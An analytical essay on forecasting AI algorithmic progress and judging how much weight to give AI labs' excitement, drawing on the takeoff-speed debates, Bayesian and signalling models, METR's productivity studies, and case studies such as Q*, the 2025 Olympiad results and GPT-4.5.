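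AI Impacts' data give this account some support. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Grace also found fewer jumps in measures of a technology's main purpose than in its secondary features. Nobody was trying very hard to build the heaviest possible ship, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and still produced an enormous jump. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as about the most extreme case that is plausible.

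Yudkowsky accepted that a worse version usually comes first but denied that it must have a noticeable effect. He argued that a design with 95% of the right ideas may achieve far less than 10% of the result. For example, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year before Bitcoin. Similarly, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

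Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons triggers the next, and the neutron count grows or shrinks depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that average is 0.999, the count shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. An engineer could turn one reactor into the other with a small adjustment.

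Machine learning has milder thresholds of this kind. With DeepSeek's training method, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so a slightly better starting model can make a great deal of progress where a weaker one would make none.

A jump caused by a threshold can sometimes be predicted. Early aeroplanes were no faster than ocean liners and couldn't fly far. Their speed and range improved over the following years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, Grace argues that before intercontinental missiles, anyone watching rocket speeds rise could have predicted a jump in the record for delivering a weapon across the ocean. To do the same in AI, forecasters would need to know which threshold mattered and have measurements of techniques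 that were still below it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer in their views than their tone suggested. They disagreed mainly about how much time would pass between a mediocre version of a technique and a powerful one. For an AI that improves itself, Yudkowsky thought it might be a month or even an hour, while Christiano expected years. If Christiano is right, then before any technique has a large effect, people should be able to find a weaker, related one that is already useful for something. If Yudkowsky is right, the weaker technique may exist but look worthless.

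Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without making predictions that could turn out wrong. When asked about Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would be very surprising. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve in small steps until they greatly sped up programming. They did improve through a long series of versions, but this is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky hadn't ruled out gradual improvement.

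One weakness of Christiano's account is that it depends on where you draw the boundaries of a field. A reader on LessWrong brought up start-ups that overtake large companies. After the fact, you can attribute almost any success, including theirs, to working in a neglected niche. Language modelling is now one of the most crowded fields in the world, but an odd technique within it may have only three people working on it.

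### Hanson's case for many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones, with each invention building on the last. Progress is "lumpy" if a few large steps account for most of it. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson argues that one small AI system is unlikely to suddenly improve itself and take over, because innovation is rarely lumpy enough.

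Hanson's evidence comes partly from research finding that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional larger one. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, isn't lumpy in any field. Hanson has said that unusually lumpy citations in machine learning would be a reason to reconsider.

Citations are a doubtful measure of how much an idea improves performance. One of Hanson's readers objected that they come mostly from academics, and companies may keep their most valuable results secret. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues measures performance instead, though it relies on a long extrapolation. It suggests much lumpier progress in language models, with two ideas responsible for most of the gain.

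Even if Hanson is right about lumpiness, progress could still be fast if researchers make many small improvements quickly. In the same conversation, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too long.

### Was the Transformer a jump?

In the discussion of Thane Ruthenis's "bear case", Ruthenis offered the Transformer as proof that small changes don't add up to a new kind of technology. The argument was that nobody could have turned the simplest neural networks into Transformers by adjusting them a little at a time, just as nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages.

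Other readers replied that there had been many steps in between. Researchers had separately invented LSTMs and residual connections. Translation systems had used attention for three years before the Transformer, and other researchers had tried self-attention, which applies attention within a single passage. The Transformer paper also combined several new details, any of which might have been necessary for its results.

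Language models older than the Transformer also improved predictably with scale, although the Transformer may have improved faster. A paper from December 2017, half a year after the Transformer paper, showed that the error of LSTMs, an older kind of network, fell as a power law. This contradicts the argument that there had been no scaling laws for language models before the Transformer, even though people had tried hard enough to build such models.

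Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found no jump in a graph of the best models' prediction error over time when Transformers arrived. At most the line became steeper, and even that might have come from a change in how people measured the error. Kwa thought another architectural innovation of the same importance would have about a 50% chance of changing only the slope.

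Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, which fits a change of slope. Because the advantage varies with compute, its size is hard to agree on. In 2021 Christiano guessed that a well-maintained LSTM would need only about three times as much compute as a Transformer, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor in the hundreds at the largest scale. Part of the difference may be that Christiano was imagining years of further work on LSTMs, which hardly anyone has done.

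Ruthenis and the other readers were partly talking about different things. When pressed, Ruthenis said the claim was that the design had changed abruptly, while Kwa meant that performance hadn't. The Transformer was a fairly large change in design, made mostly from existing parts, and its effect on performance built up over several years as developers used more compute.

Machine translation broke more completely with its earlier methods. Until about 2014, the best translation systems were complicated and built from hand-designed components. Neural networks worked in an entirely different way and overtook them within a few years. Nobody could have arrived at the neural systems by refining the old ones. Yet Christiano saw long, gradual improvement in translation quality, with no big jumps.

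Ruthenis suggested why a new kind of technology so often leaves the performance trend intact. It starts out worse than the old one, and people tinker with it. Users switch as soon as it is slightly better, so the record rises only slightly when they do. Kwa noted that cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses. For AI, this means that a graph of the best available systems will not show a replacement that is improving quickly from a lower level.

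### Two histories with the same total

Suppose that algorithms have become 100 times more efficient over ten years. They might have improved by a factor of about 1.58 every year, or by a factor of 20 in one year and about 1.2 in each of the other nine. Both histories fit the ten-year total, but they lead to different forecasts.

For the jumpy history, we assume each future year has an independent 10% chance of a 20-fold gain. The 10% figure is little more than a guess because it comes from a single event.

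| | Steady history | Jumpy history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over the past ten years | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast for next year | 1.58 | 90% chance of 1.2, 10% chance of 20 |
| Forecast for the next ten years | About 100 | 35% chance of about 6, 39% chance of about 100, 26% chance of over 1,600 |

If progress comes in sudden jumps, forecasters who extend a steady trend will be too optimistic about most years and badly unprepared for the years when the jumps happen.

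There is evidence for both steady progress and sudden jumps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, each of which sped up training by an average factor of 1.14. But because the contest uses a small model, an idea like the Chinchilla correction, which matters mainly in large models, would probably help little. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues does include such ideas, and it suggests that progress came in sudden jumps.

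Yearly data would be of limited help in distinguishing one large advance from many small ones, because a single idea can produce a smooth curve. An architecture whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's does over the LSTM, will seem to improve every year that a lab buys more computers. A graph of that improvement would look like the result of many small discoveries, even if nobody had discovered anything since the first year.

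### Breakthroughs already in the trend

A sceptic can use past breakthroughs to argue against getting excited about a new one. The trend in algorithmic efficiency already includes the gains from the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and every other idea that worked, so anyone who extends the trend is assuming that researchers will keep finding ideas of that kind. Adding the effect of a new one to the forecast would count it twice.

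How much this matters depends on how rare the breakthrough is. A forecaster who expects a 100-fold gain over ten years has in effect allowed for a 1.58-fold gain this year. In the steady history, that gain arrives and the forecast shouldn't change. In the jumpy history, if a 20-fold gain arrives, it is 12.6 times what the forecast allowed for, so the ten-year forecast should rise from 100-fold to about 1,260-fold. Multiplying the whole forecast by 20 would give 2,000-fold, which is too high because the forecast already included some gain for this year.

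So the sceptic is right about the improvements that leading labs find all the time, but mostly wrong about a confirmed advance so large that one like it happens once a decade. People who hear a rumour can rarely tell which kind it is about.

A real jump can also be a sign that the rate of progress has changed. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and people already suspected that these trends contained jumps. Still, if the pattern holds, a forecaster who treats a confirmed jump as a one-off gain will underestimate the progress that follows.

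The sceptic's argument also implies that if past breakthroughs helped produce the trend, researchers must keep making them for it to continue. In the jumpy history, a year without a breakthrough brings a gain of 1.2, well below the 1.58 needed to stay on trend. A sceptic who expects every new technique to disappoint should therefore forecast slower progress than the trend, unless many small improvements can make up the difference.

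## What a lab's excitement tells an outsider

Forecasters with a prior still have to decide how far to update it when a lab seems excited. They can treat the excitement like testimony from a witness with a stake in the case, who may be honest but wrong, and ask how likely the lab would be to seem just as excited if the facts were different.

Suppose 5% of the techniques a lab seriously pursues turn out to be large advances. When a technique is a large advance, the lab's staff are visibly excited about it 90% of the time. When it isn't, they are excited 30% of the time, because early results looked good or they have spent months on it. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds given excitement are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

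These rates are invented, but they show that the posterior depends more on how often staff get excited about other techniques than on how often they get excited about large advances. If staff were always excited about a large advance, the posterior would rise only from 14% to 15%. If they got excited about only 5% of the other techniques, it would rise to 49%.

Many of the other techniques will be small improvements of the kind Dario Amodei describes, and staff will often be excited about those too.

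### Ten labs at once

The calculation assumes the forecaster picked the lab before hearing anything. In practice, people follow many labs and hear about whichever ones are excited. Suppose ten labs have one technique each, and the same rates apply. If none of them has a large advance, the chance that at least one is excited is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. If exactly one has a large advance, the chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.7^9, or 99.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from hearing that some lab is excited.

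Knowing which labs are excited is more useful, as long as the forecaster also counts the quiet ones. With these rates, quiet staff have a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or one-seventh, which lowers that lab's chance of a large advance from 5% to 0.7%. If three labs are excited and seven are quiet, the chance that at least one of the ten has a large advance falls from 40% to 39%. A forecaster who raises the three excited labs to 14% but forgets to lower the other seven gets 55%.

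The same mistake is possible with a single lab that tries ten techniques in turn.

### What changes the ratio

The best reason to listen to a lab's staff is that they have seen results that nobody else has. If they have compared the technique with a well-tuned baseline at several scales, their excitement will seldom be mistaken, and the 49% figure may be more accurate than the 14% one. If they have only a promising idea and one small experiment, they know little more than an outsider who has read a description of the technique.

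Financial and recruiting incentives, by contrast, make excitement more likely when there is no large advance. Staff who own shares gain if investors believe that the lab is ahead, and a lab that sounds exciting finds it easier to recruit. If these incentives raise the rate of excitement without a large advance from 30% to 60%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the posterior to 7%. Secrecy can weaken the evidence just as much. A lab with a real advance may hide it from competitors. If its excitement becomes visible only 45% of the time, and the rate for other techniques stays at 30%, the ratio is again 1.5, and silence is also much weaker evidence against a large advance.

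Several reports may also come from one source. Three independent reports with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27 and raise a 5% prior to 59%. If all three reporters spoke to the same employee, the combined ratio is still about 3. Repetition is easy to miss when the copies appear in different places. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), both available in November 2026, are largely the same article.

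Researchers also become attached to their own work. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted about a quarter of the papers it received in 2021. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked submitters how likely each of their papers was to get in, and the median answer was 70%. At least 30% of those with rejected papers said their opinion of the paper had improved after the review. Submitters were better at ranking their own papers against one another, and their rankings agreed with the reviewers' decisions about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as co-authors agreed among themselves. A lab's researchers may likewise know which of their techniques is the most promising without knowing how likely it is to work.

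A forecaster could use a lab's record to replace the invented rates with real ones. If a lab has hinted at eight techniques in the past and two were large advances, the forecaster can skip Bayes' rule and start from 25%, though with only eight cases the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Finding all eight is difficult because people remember the hints that led to advances, and labs rarely announce that a technique they hinted at failed.

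### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when to believe an interested party. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. The sender faces no penalty for lying. The paper shows that the sender can convey only a rough range for what they know, not the exact value.

A small example of this kind of model shows why. Suppose a technique's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Outsiders want to believe the truth, while the lab wants them to believe a number 0.1 higher. Outsiders can't trust an exact figure, because a lab whose technique is at 0.5 would report 0.6. But they can trust a vaguer message, either "weak" for anything below 0.3 or "promising" for anything above. Outsiders who hear "weak" estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who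 hear "promising" estimate 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, halfway between the two estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A lab at 0.2 would like them to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it prefers "weak".

If the lab wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message is informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and talk is worthless when their interests are completely opposed. A lab and its audience are usually in between, because the lab gains from hype but also wants people to believe it next time.

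Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how an interested party can be more convincing. In a simple version of the model, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A qualification costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75, and doesn't improve anyone's work. Employers pay 2 to people who have it and 1 to people who don't. The extra 1 in pay is more than the qualification costs the more productive workers but less than it costs the others, so only the more productive workers get it. Employers can therefore rely on the qualification to tell the two groups apart.

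A costly signal is an action that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what it conveys. For example, a lab that moves half its chips from its main product to a new technique will lose a lot if the technique fails. A new data centre may cost billions, but it doesn't signal confidence in the lab's latest technique, because the lab would want one whether or not the technique worked.

The workers in Spence's model know how productive they are, but a lab can be wrong about its own technique. A costly signal is therefore good evidence that the lab is sincere, but only indirect evidence that it is right.

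*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A company's statements to its investors fall in between, since the company can lie but could be sued for it. With verifiable disclosure, a listener can often assume the worst about whatever the speaker withholds, because anyone with good results would show them. That inference is much weaker for AI labs, which have an innocent reason to hide good results from their rivals.

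### From a vague post to a reproduced result

The table ranks some common signals. The ratios are guesses, and each row assumes that the claim, if true, would be a large advance.

| Signal | How it could still mislead | Guessed ratio | Posterior from a 5% prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee posts that something big is coming | Posting is free, and almost any release would fit | 1.1 | 5.5% |
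| A reporter describes excitement about a particular technique | The staff have a stake, or early results are wrong | 3 | 14% |
| The lab moves many of its people and chips to the technique | The lab is sincere but mistaken | 6 | 24% |
| The lab publishes scores and explains the method | The baseline is weak, or test questions have leaked | 10 | 34% |
| Outside testers check the result with private access | They see only what the lab shows them | 30 | 61% |
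| Independent groups reproduce the result | They may share a flawed baseline or test | 200 | 91% |

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the rows together, because one flawed experiment could lead the lab to get excited, reallocate its chips and publish a score. All three signals would then reflect the same mistake.

Outside testing with private access is rare, but in 2026 the nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research overall, rather than testing a single technique. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR reviewed results from unreleased models, computing and staffing data and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. By Lorica's account,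 the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other labs' models.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. So most readers still have to rely on testimony, but METR has less to gain than Anthropic does. METR takes no payment from AI companies, as KSL notes, although they do give it access to their models.

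### When people misjudge their own tools

The lab staff's direct experience seems like a good reason to trust them. METR tested this kind of experience in 2025. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) reports that METR wanted to know how close AI was to automating a lab's research engineers, and that people often suggested just asking lab employees how much the tools helped.

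*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of 246 real tasks the programmers supplied. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

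The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers were clearly wrong about how much they had gained. Outsiders did even worse. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%, according to the trial's abstract, which Language Log reprints in *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

The slowdown result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with newer tools, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took part again, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI. For 47 new programmers the reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, and both estimates are probably too low. Many people refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and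 the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the old one. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median estimate was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might quickly build an elaborate chart that the project hardly needs. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more for value. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

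Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff figures very weak evidence, partly because people had answered informal polls with little thought. The two figures also measure different things. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast.

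An earlier staff survey had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked what a later claim of a fourfold gain meant. One possible reading it gave was that AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour.

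Counting output is an alternative to asking people. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation makes the big assumption that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

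None of this transfers directly to a lab's opinion of a new training technique. The programmers had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they never saw the answer, whereas a lab that tests a technique trains models with and without it and can compare their errors. The METR trial is a good reason to distrust a researcher who says a tool has transformed the lab's work, but a much weaker reason to distrust one who has just seen the new method beat a tuned baseline at five scales.

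### News that forecasters already expected

Even a confirmed result may not justify changing a forecast much. After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, one person in an online discussion said the news hadn't changed their forecasts because they had already adjusted them when the Q* rumours appeared a year earlier. Someone else objected that a rumour is not a demonstration, and that if you hear second-hand that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and then see it land heads, you should still update. The first person agreed, but replied that if you know the coin is biased 95 to 5 in favour of heads, seeing heads won't change your view much.

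Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if a lab's technique works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Before the news, the forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thought the technique was to work.

| Chance the technique works | Forecast before the news | Change if it works | Change if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | +20 points | −20 points |
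| 80% | 52% | +8 points | −32 points |
| 95% | 58% | +2 points | −38 points |

A forecaster who was already 95% sure of a breakthrough will barely change their forecast if it happens, but should change it a lot if it doesn't. People who say their forecasts already account for a breakthrough should therefore be ready to make a large correction if it never arrives.

It is harder to justify being 95% sure based on a rumour. A forecaster who starts at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361 to reach 95%, and one who starts at 50% needs a ratio of 19. The person in the discussion had a reason to start high because many researchers had already been trying to combine language models with search. But the other person said 95% was far more confident than forecasters had been, and asked for a public prediction. The only record was a private message from December 2023 that gave no probabilities,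 and after an announcement people can very easily believe they had expected it all along.

The size of the result also matters. Someone who expects about 80 heads in 100 tosses learns little from seeing 80, but should reconsider after seeing 95. Likewise, a forecaster who expected a technique to work may still have expected a much smaller gain.

### Dismissing too much

It is also a mistake to give a lab's excitement no weight, unless its staff would be equally excited with or without a large advance. Excitement would be a bad sign only if staff were more excited about techniques that aren't large advances. This could happen if a lab hid its best work and talked up its weaker projects to raise money, but a sceptic would need evidence that it was doing so. In the example where staff are excited about 60% of the techniques that aren't large advances, their excitement still raises the probability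 of a large advance from 5% to 7%.

A lab's interests don't always favour exaggeration, either. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in 2026, which usually gives a company a reason to sound impressive. But METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reports. Rapid progress is not obviously good news for a company in a report about risks.

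The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's conclusions surprised people only because they had ignored what insiders were openly telling them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for one of its models.

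This is a single case, and Zvi brought it up after the insiders had turned out to be right. METR's central estimate is also uncertain enough that Greenblatt may not have been far off. Still, an outsider who dismissed the employees' reports completely would have missed a real acceleration, though taking their twelvefold figure as the company's pace would have overestimated that pace about sixfold.

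## Cases of lab excitement and what followed

Several labs have shown excitement about a technique that outsiders could judge later. For each case, we can ask what an outsider should have believed at the time. We can't estimate a success rate from these cases, because they are famous and so not a random sample. People still talk about Q* partly because a product followed, and hardly anyone remembers the hints from 2023 that led to nothing.

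### Q*

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Reuters then reported a possible explanation. Unnamed sources said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards human-level AI. With a great deal of computing power, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of a primary school pupil, which made researchers very optimistic about what would come next.

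Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. The sources' motives are not publicly known, but OpenAI's employees had a financial stake because they were waiting to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

The result also sounded unimpressive. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The excitement made sense only if the important part was the new model's method, and the report gave almost no detail about that. Gary Marcus mocked the idea that solving school arithmetic pointed to a danger to humanity, and sources quoted in *The Atlantic* also doubted the more dramatic accounts.

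Some better evidence was public. In May 2023 OpenAI researchers had published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had one language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each math problem, and used a second model, which judged each step, to pick one. On a set of competition problems, the solution it picked was right 78% of the time, compared with 70% when they took the most common answer. Anyone who had read the paper knew that OpenAI was working on mathematical reasoning and had found at least one method that helped.

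Outsiders could not test the work for another ten months. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September the company released o1, which journalists identified as the result. OpenAI reported that o1 got 74% of the problems right on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each problem. GPT-4o, its best earlier model, got 12%. OpenAI announced the next version, o3, that December. ARC Prize tested o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and it scored 87.5% in a very expensive configuration. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same benchmark.

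OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which earlier models had managed 2%. When Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the version that OpenAI released, it solved about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more compute in its test, and the released model was not the same one. Even 10% was a big improvement, but a forecaster who relied on the announcement would have overestimated the released model's ability.

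So the technique succeeded, if the journalists were right about its connection to o1. But other accounts contradicted the story that it got Altman dismissed. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge almost immediately that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review and didn't publish it in full, but Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave a similar explanation that May. She said he had repeatedly withheld information from the board.

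Many people treated the two stories as one, reasoning that Q* must be extraordinary if it was frightening enough to bring down a chief executive. That inference no longer held once the dismissal had another explanation, but the sources' description of the technique was no less credible than before. Sceptics could make the opposite mistake of concluding from the doubts about the letter story that there was no breakthrough.

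A reasonable reader in November 2023 might have given OpenAI's work on reasoning a 15% chance of producing a large advance, which is higher than usual because of the published paper. A reporter's account of staff excitement might have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the probability to about 35%. The report was much weaker evidence that Q* threatened humanity, because staff might well have been just as worried about a technique that only improved mathematics.

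### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked each proof, and the model earned 35 of 42 points.

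For forecasters, Wei's description of the method mattered more than the medal. Wei said the team had advanced general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more compute when answering, and had not built a narrow system for this competition. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said new techniques had made language models much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify. This was a bold claim because reinforcement learning had worked best where a program could check a final answer, whereas an Olympiad proof may run to several pages and can fail because of one wrong step.

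Wei and Brown had the usual stake in their employer, and OpenAI was also competing with other labs. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had earned the same score, this time officially marked by the Olympiad's coordinators.

Outsiders could check much more than they could with Q*. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could read them. Outsiders also had an independent baseline, because MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had just given the same problems to the best models on the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13 points, well short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

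The proofs didn't show how OpenAI had obtained them. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that results depend heavily on the conditions. If a team of students could discuss each problem for days and hand in only their best attempt, they might win gold even though none would have won a medal alone. Nobody could properly compare the model with the students or with other models without knowing how much compute it had used or how it had chosen among attempts. The Olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the methods.

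A few days later, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems. They had the model write a solution, then repeatedly criticise and correct it, and gave it a short hint on two of the problems. Some of the difference between 13 and 35 points could therefore come from the procedure used to run a model. This made it less certain that OpenAI's training method was a large advance.

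Later results supported the claim that the method was general. In August OpenAI entered a set of reasoning models in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI said it had not trained them for the contest. Their score would have placed sixth among the human competitors. At the world finals of a university programming contest in September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last.

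But programs are easy to check, so these contests provide little evidence about Brown's claim. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, provides better evidence. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used those grades to reward another for writing them. It reported that the resulting system solved five of the six problems from the same Olympiad, and it released the weights. Although this doesn't reveal what OpenAI did, it shows that reinforcement learning can work on proofs without a program that checks them, and that another lab could achieve this within four months. Proofs still have a definite standard of correctness, unlike business plans or novels.

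On the day of the announcement, an outsider could have been nearly certain that a language model had written good proofs. They should have given perhaps a 50% chance to the claim of a new general technique, since the people making it knew the method and had described it specifically enough that results from later models could show they were wrong. Google DeepMind's result then made it more likely that the field as a whole had advanced, and less likely that OpenAI had a secret no one else knew.

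### GPT-4.5

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI bet mainly on scale. It had been developing the very large model under the name Orion, and outsiders expected it to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In November 2024 The Information reported that employees who had tried it saw a smaller improvement. Bloomberg reported that the model had fallen short of the company's hopes and struggled with programming questions unlike those in its training data.

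The public hints were much more enthusiastic. Shortly before the release, Altman wrote that testers with good taste were having more of a "feel the AGI" moment than expected. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) When OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025, Altman said it was the first that felt like talking to a thoughtful person. He also warned that it was giant and expensive and wouldn't do especially well on benchmarks.

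OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5, for GPT-4o and for o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at everything in the table, and far better at recalling facts. But developers paid 30 times as much for each token the model read and 15 times as much for each token it wrote. Andrej Karpathy posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without saying which was which, and in four of them most voters preferred GPT-4. Marcus called the new model a "nothing burger". In April OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, because a cheaper model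 did similar or better work.

The comparison with o3-mini is a slightly unfair test of scaling, because GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reinforcement learning that taught o3-mini to reason. A stronger starting model usually gains more from such training, so OpenAI's disappointment doesn't prove that larger models had stopped being useful.

The leaks were the most informative evidence before the release. Employees gain little by telling reporters that their company's next product is a letdown, so such reports are less likely to be false than rumours of a triumph. The leaks also included a specific weakness, programming, which the published scores partly confirmed. Altman's remark about testers included no task, score or comparison, so outsiders who had read the November reports had no good reason to change their minds because of it.

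### Subquadratic and Dragon Hatchling

A start-up that says it has trained a new kind of model also has to convince people that it has the chips and staff to do so, which they already believe of OpenAI.

Subquadratic, a start-up, claimed in 2026 to have a language model with a form of attention that needs much less computation. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier token, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, and doubling its length quadruples that number. *Sparse attention* compares each token with only a limited number of others. If that limit is *k*, the text needs about *n* × *k* comparisons, which only doubles when the text doubles in length.

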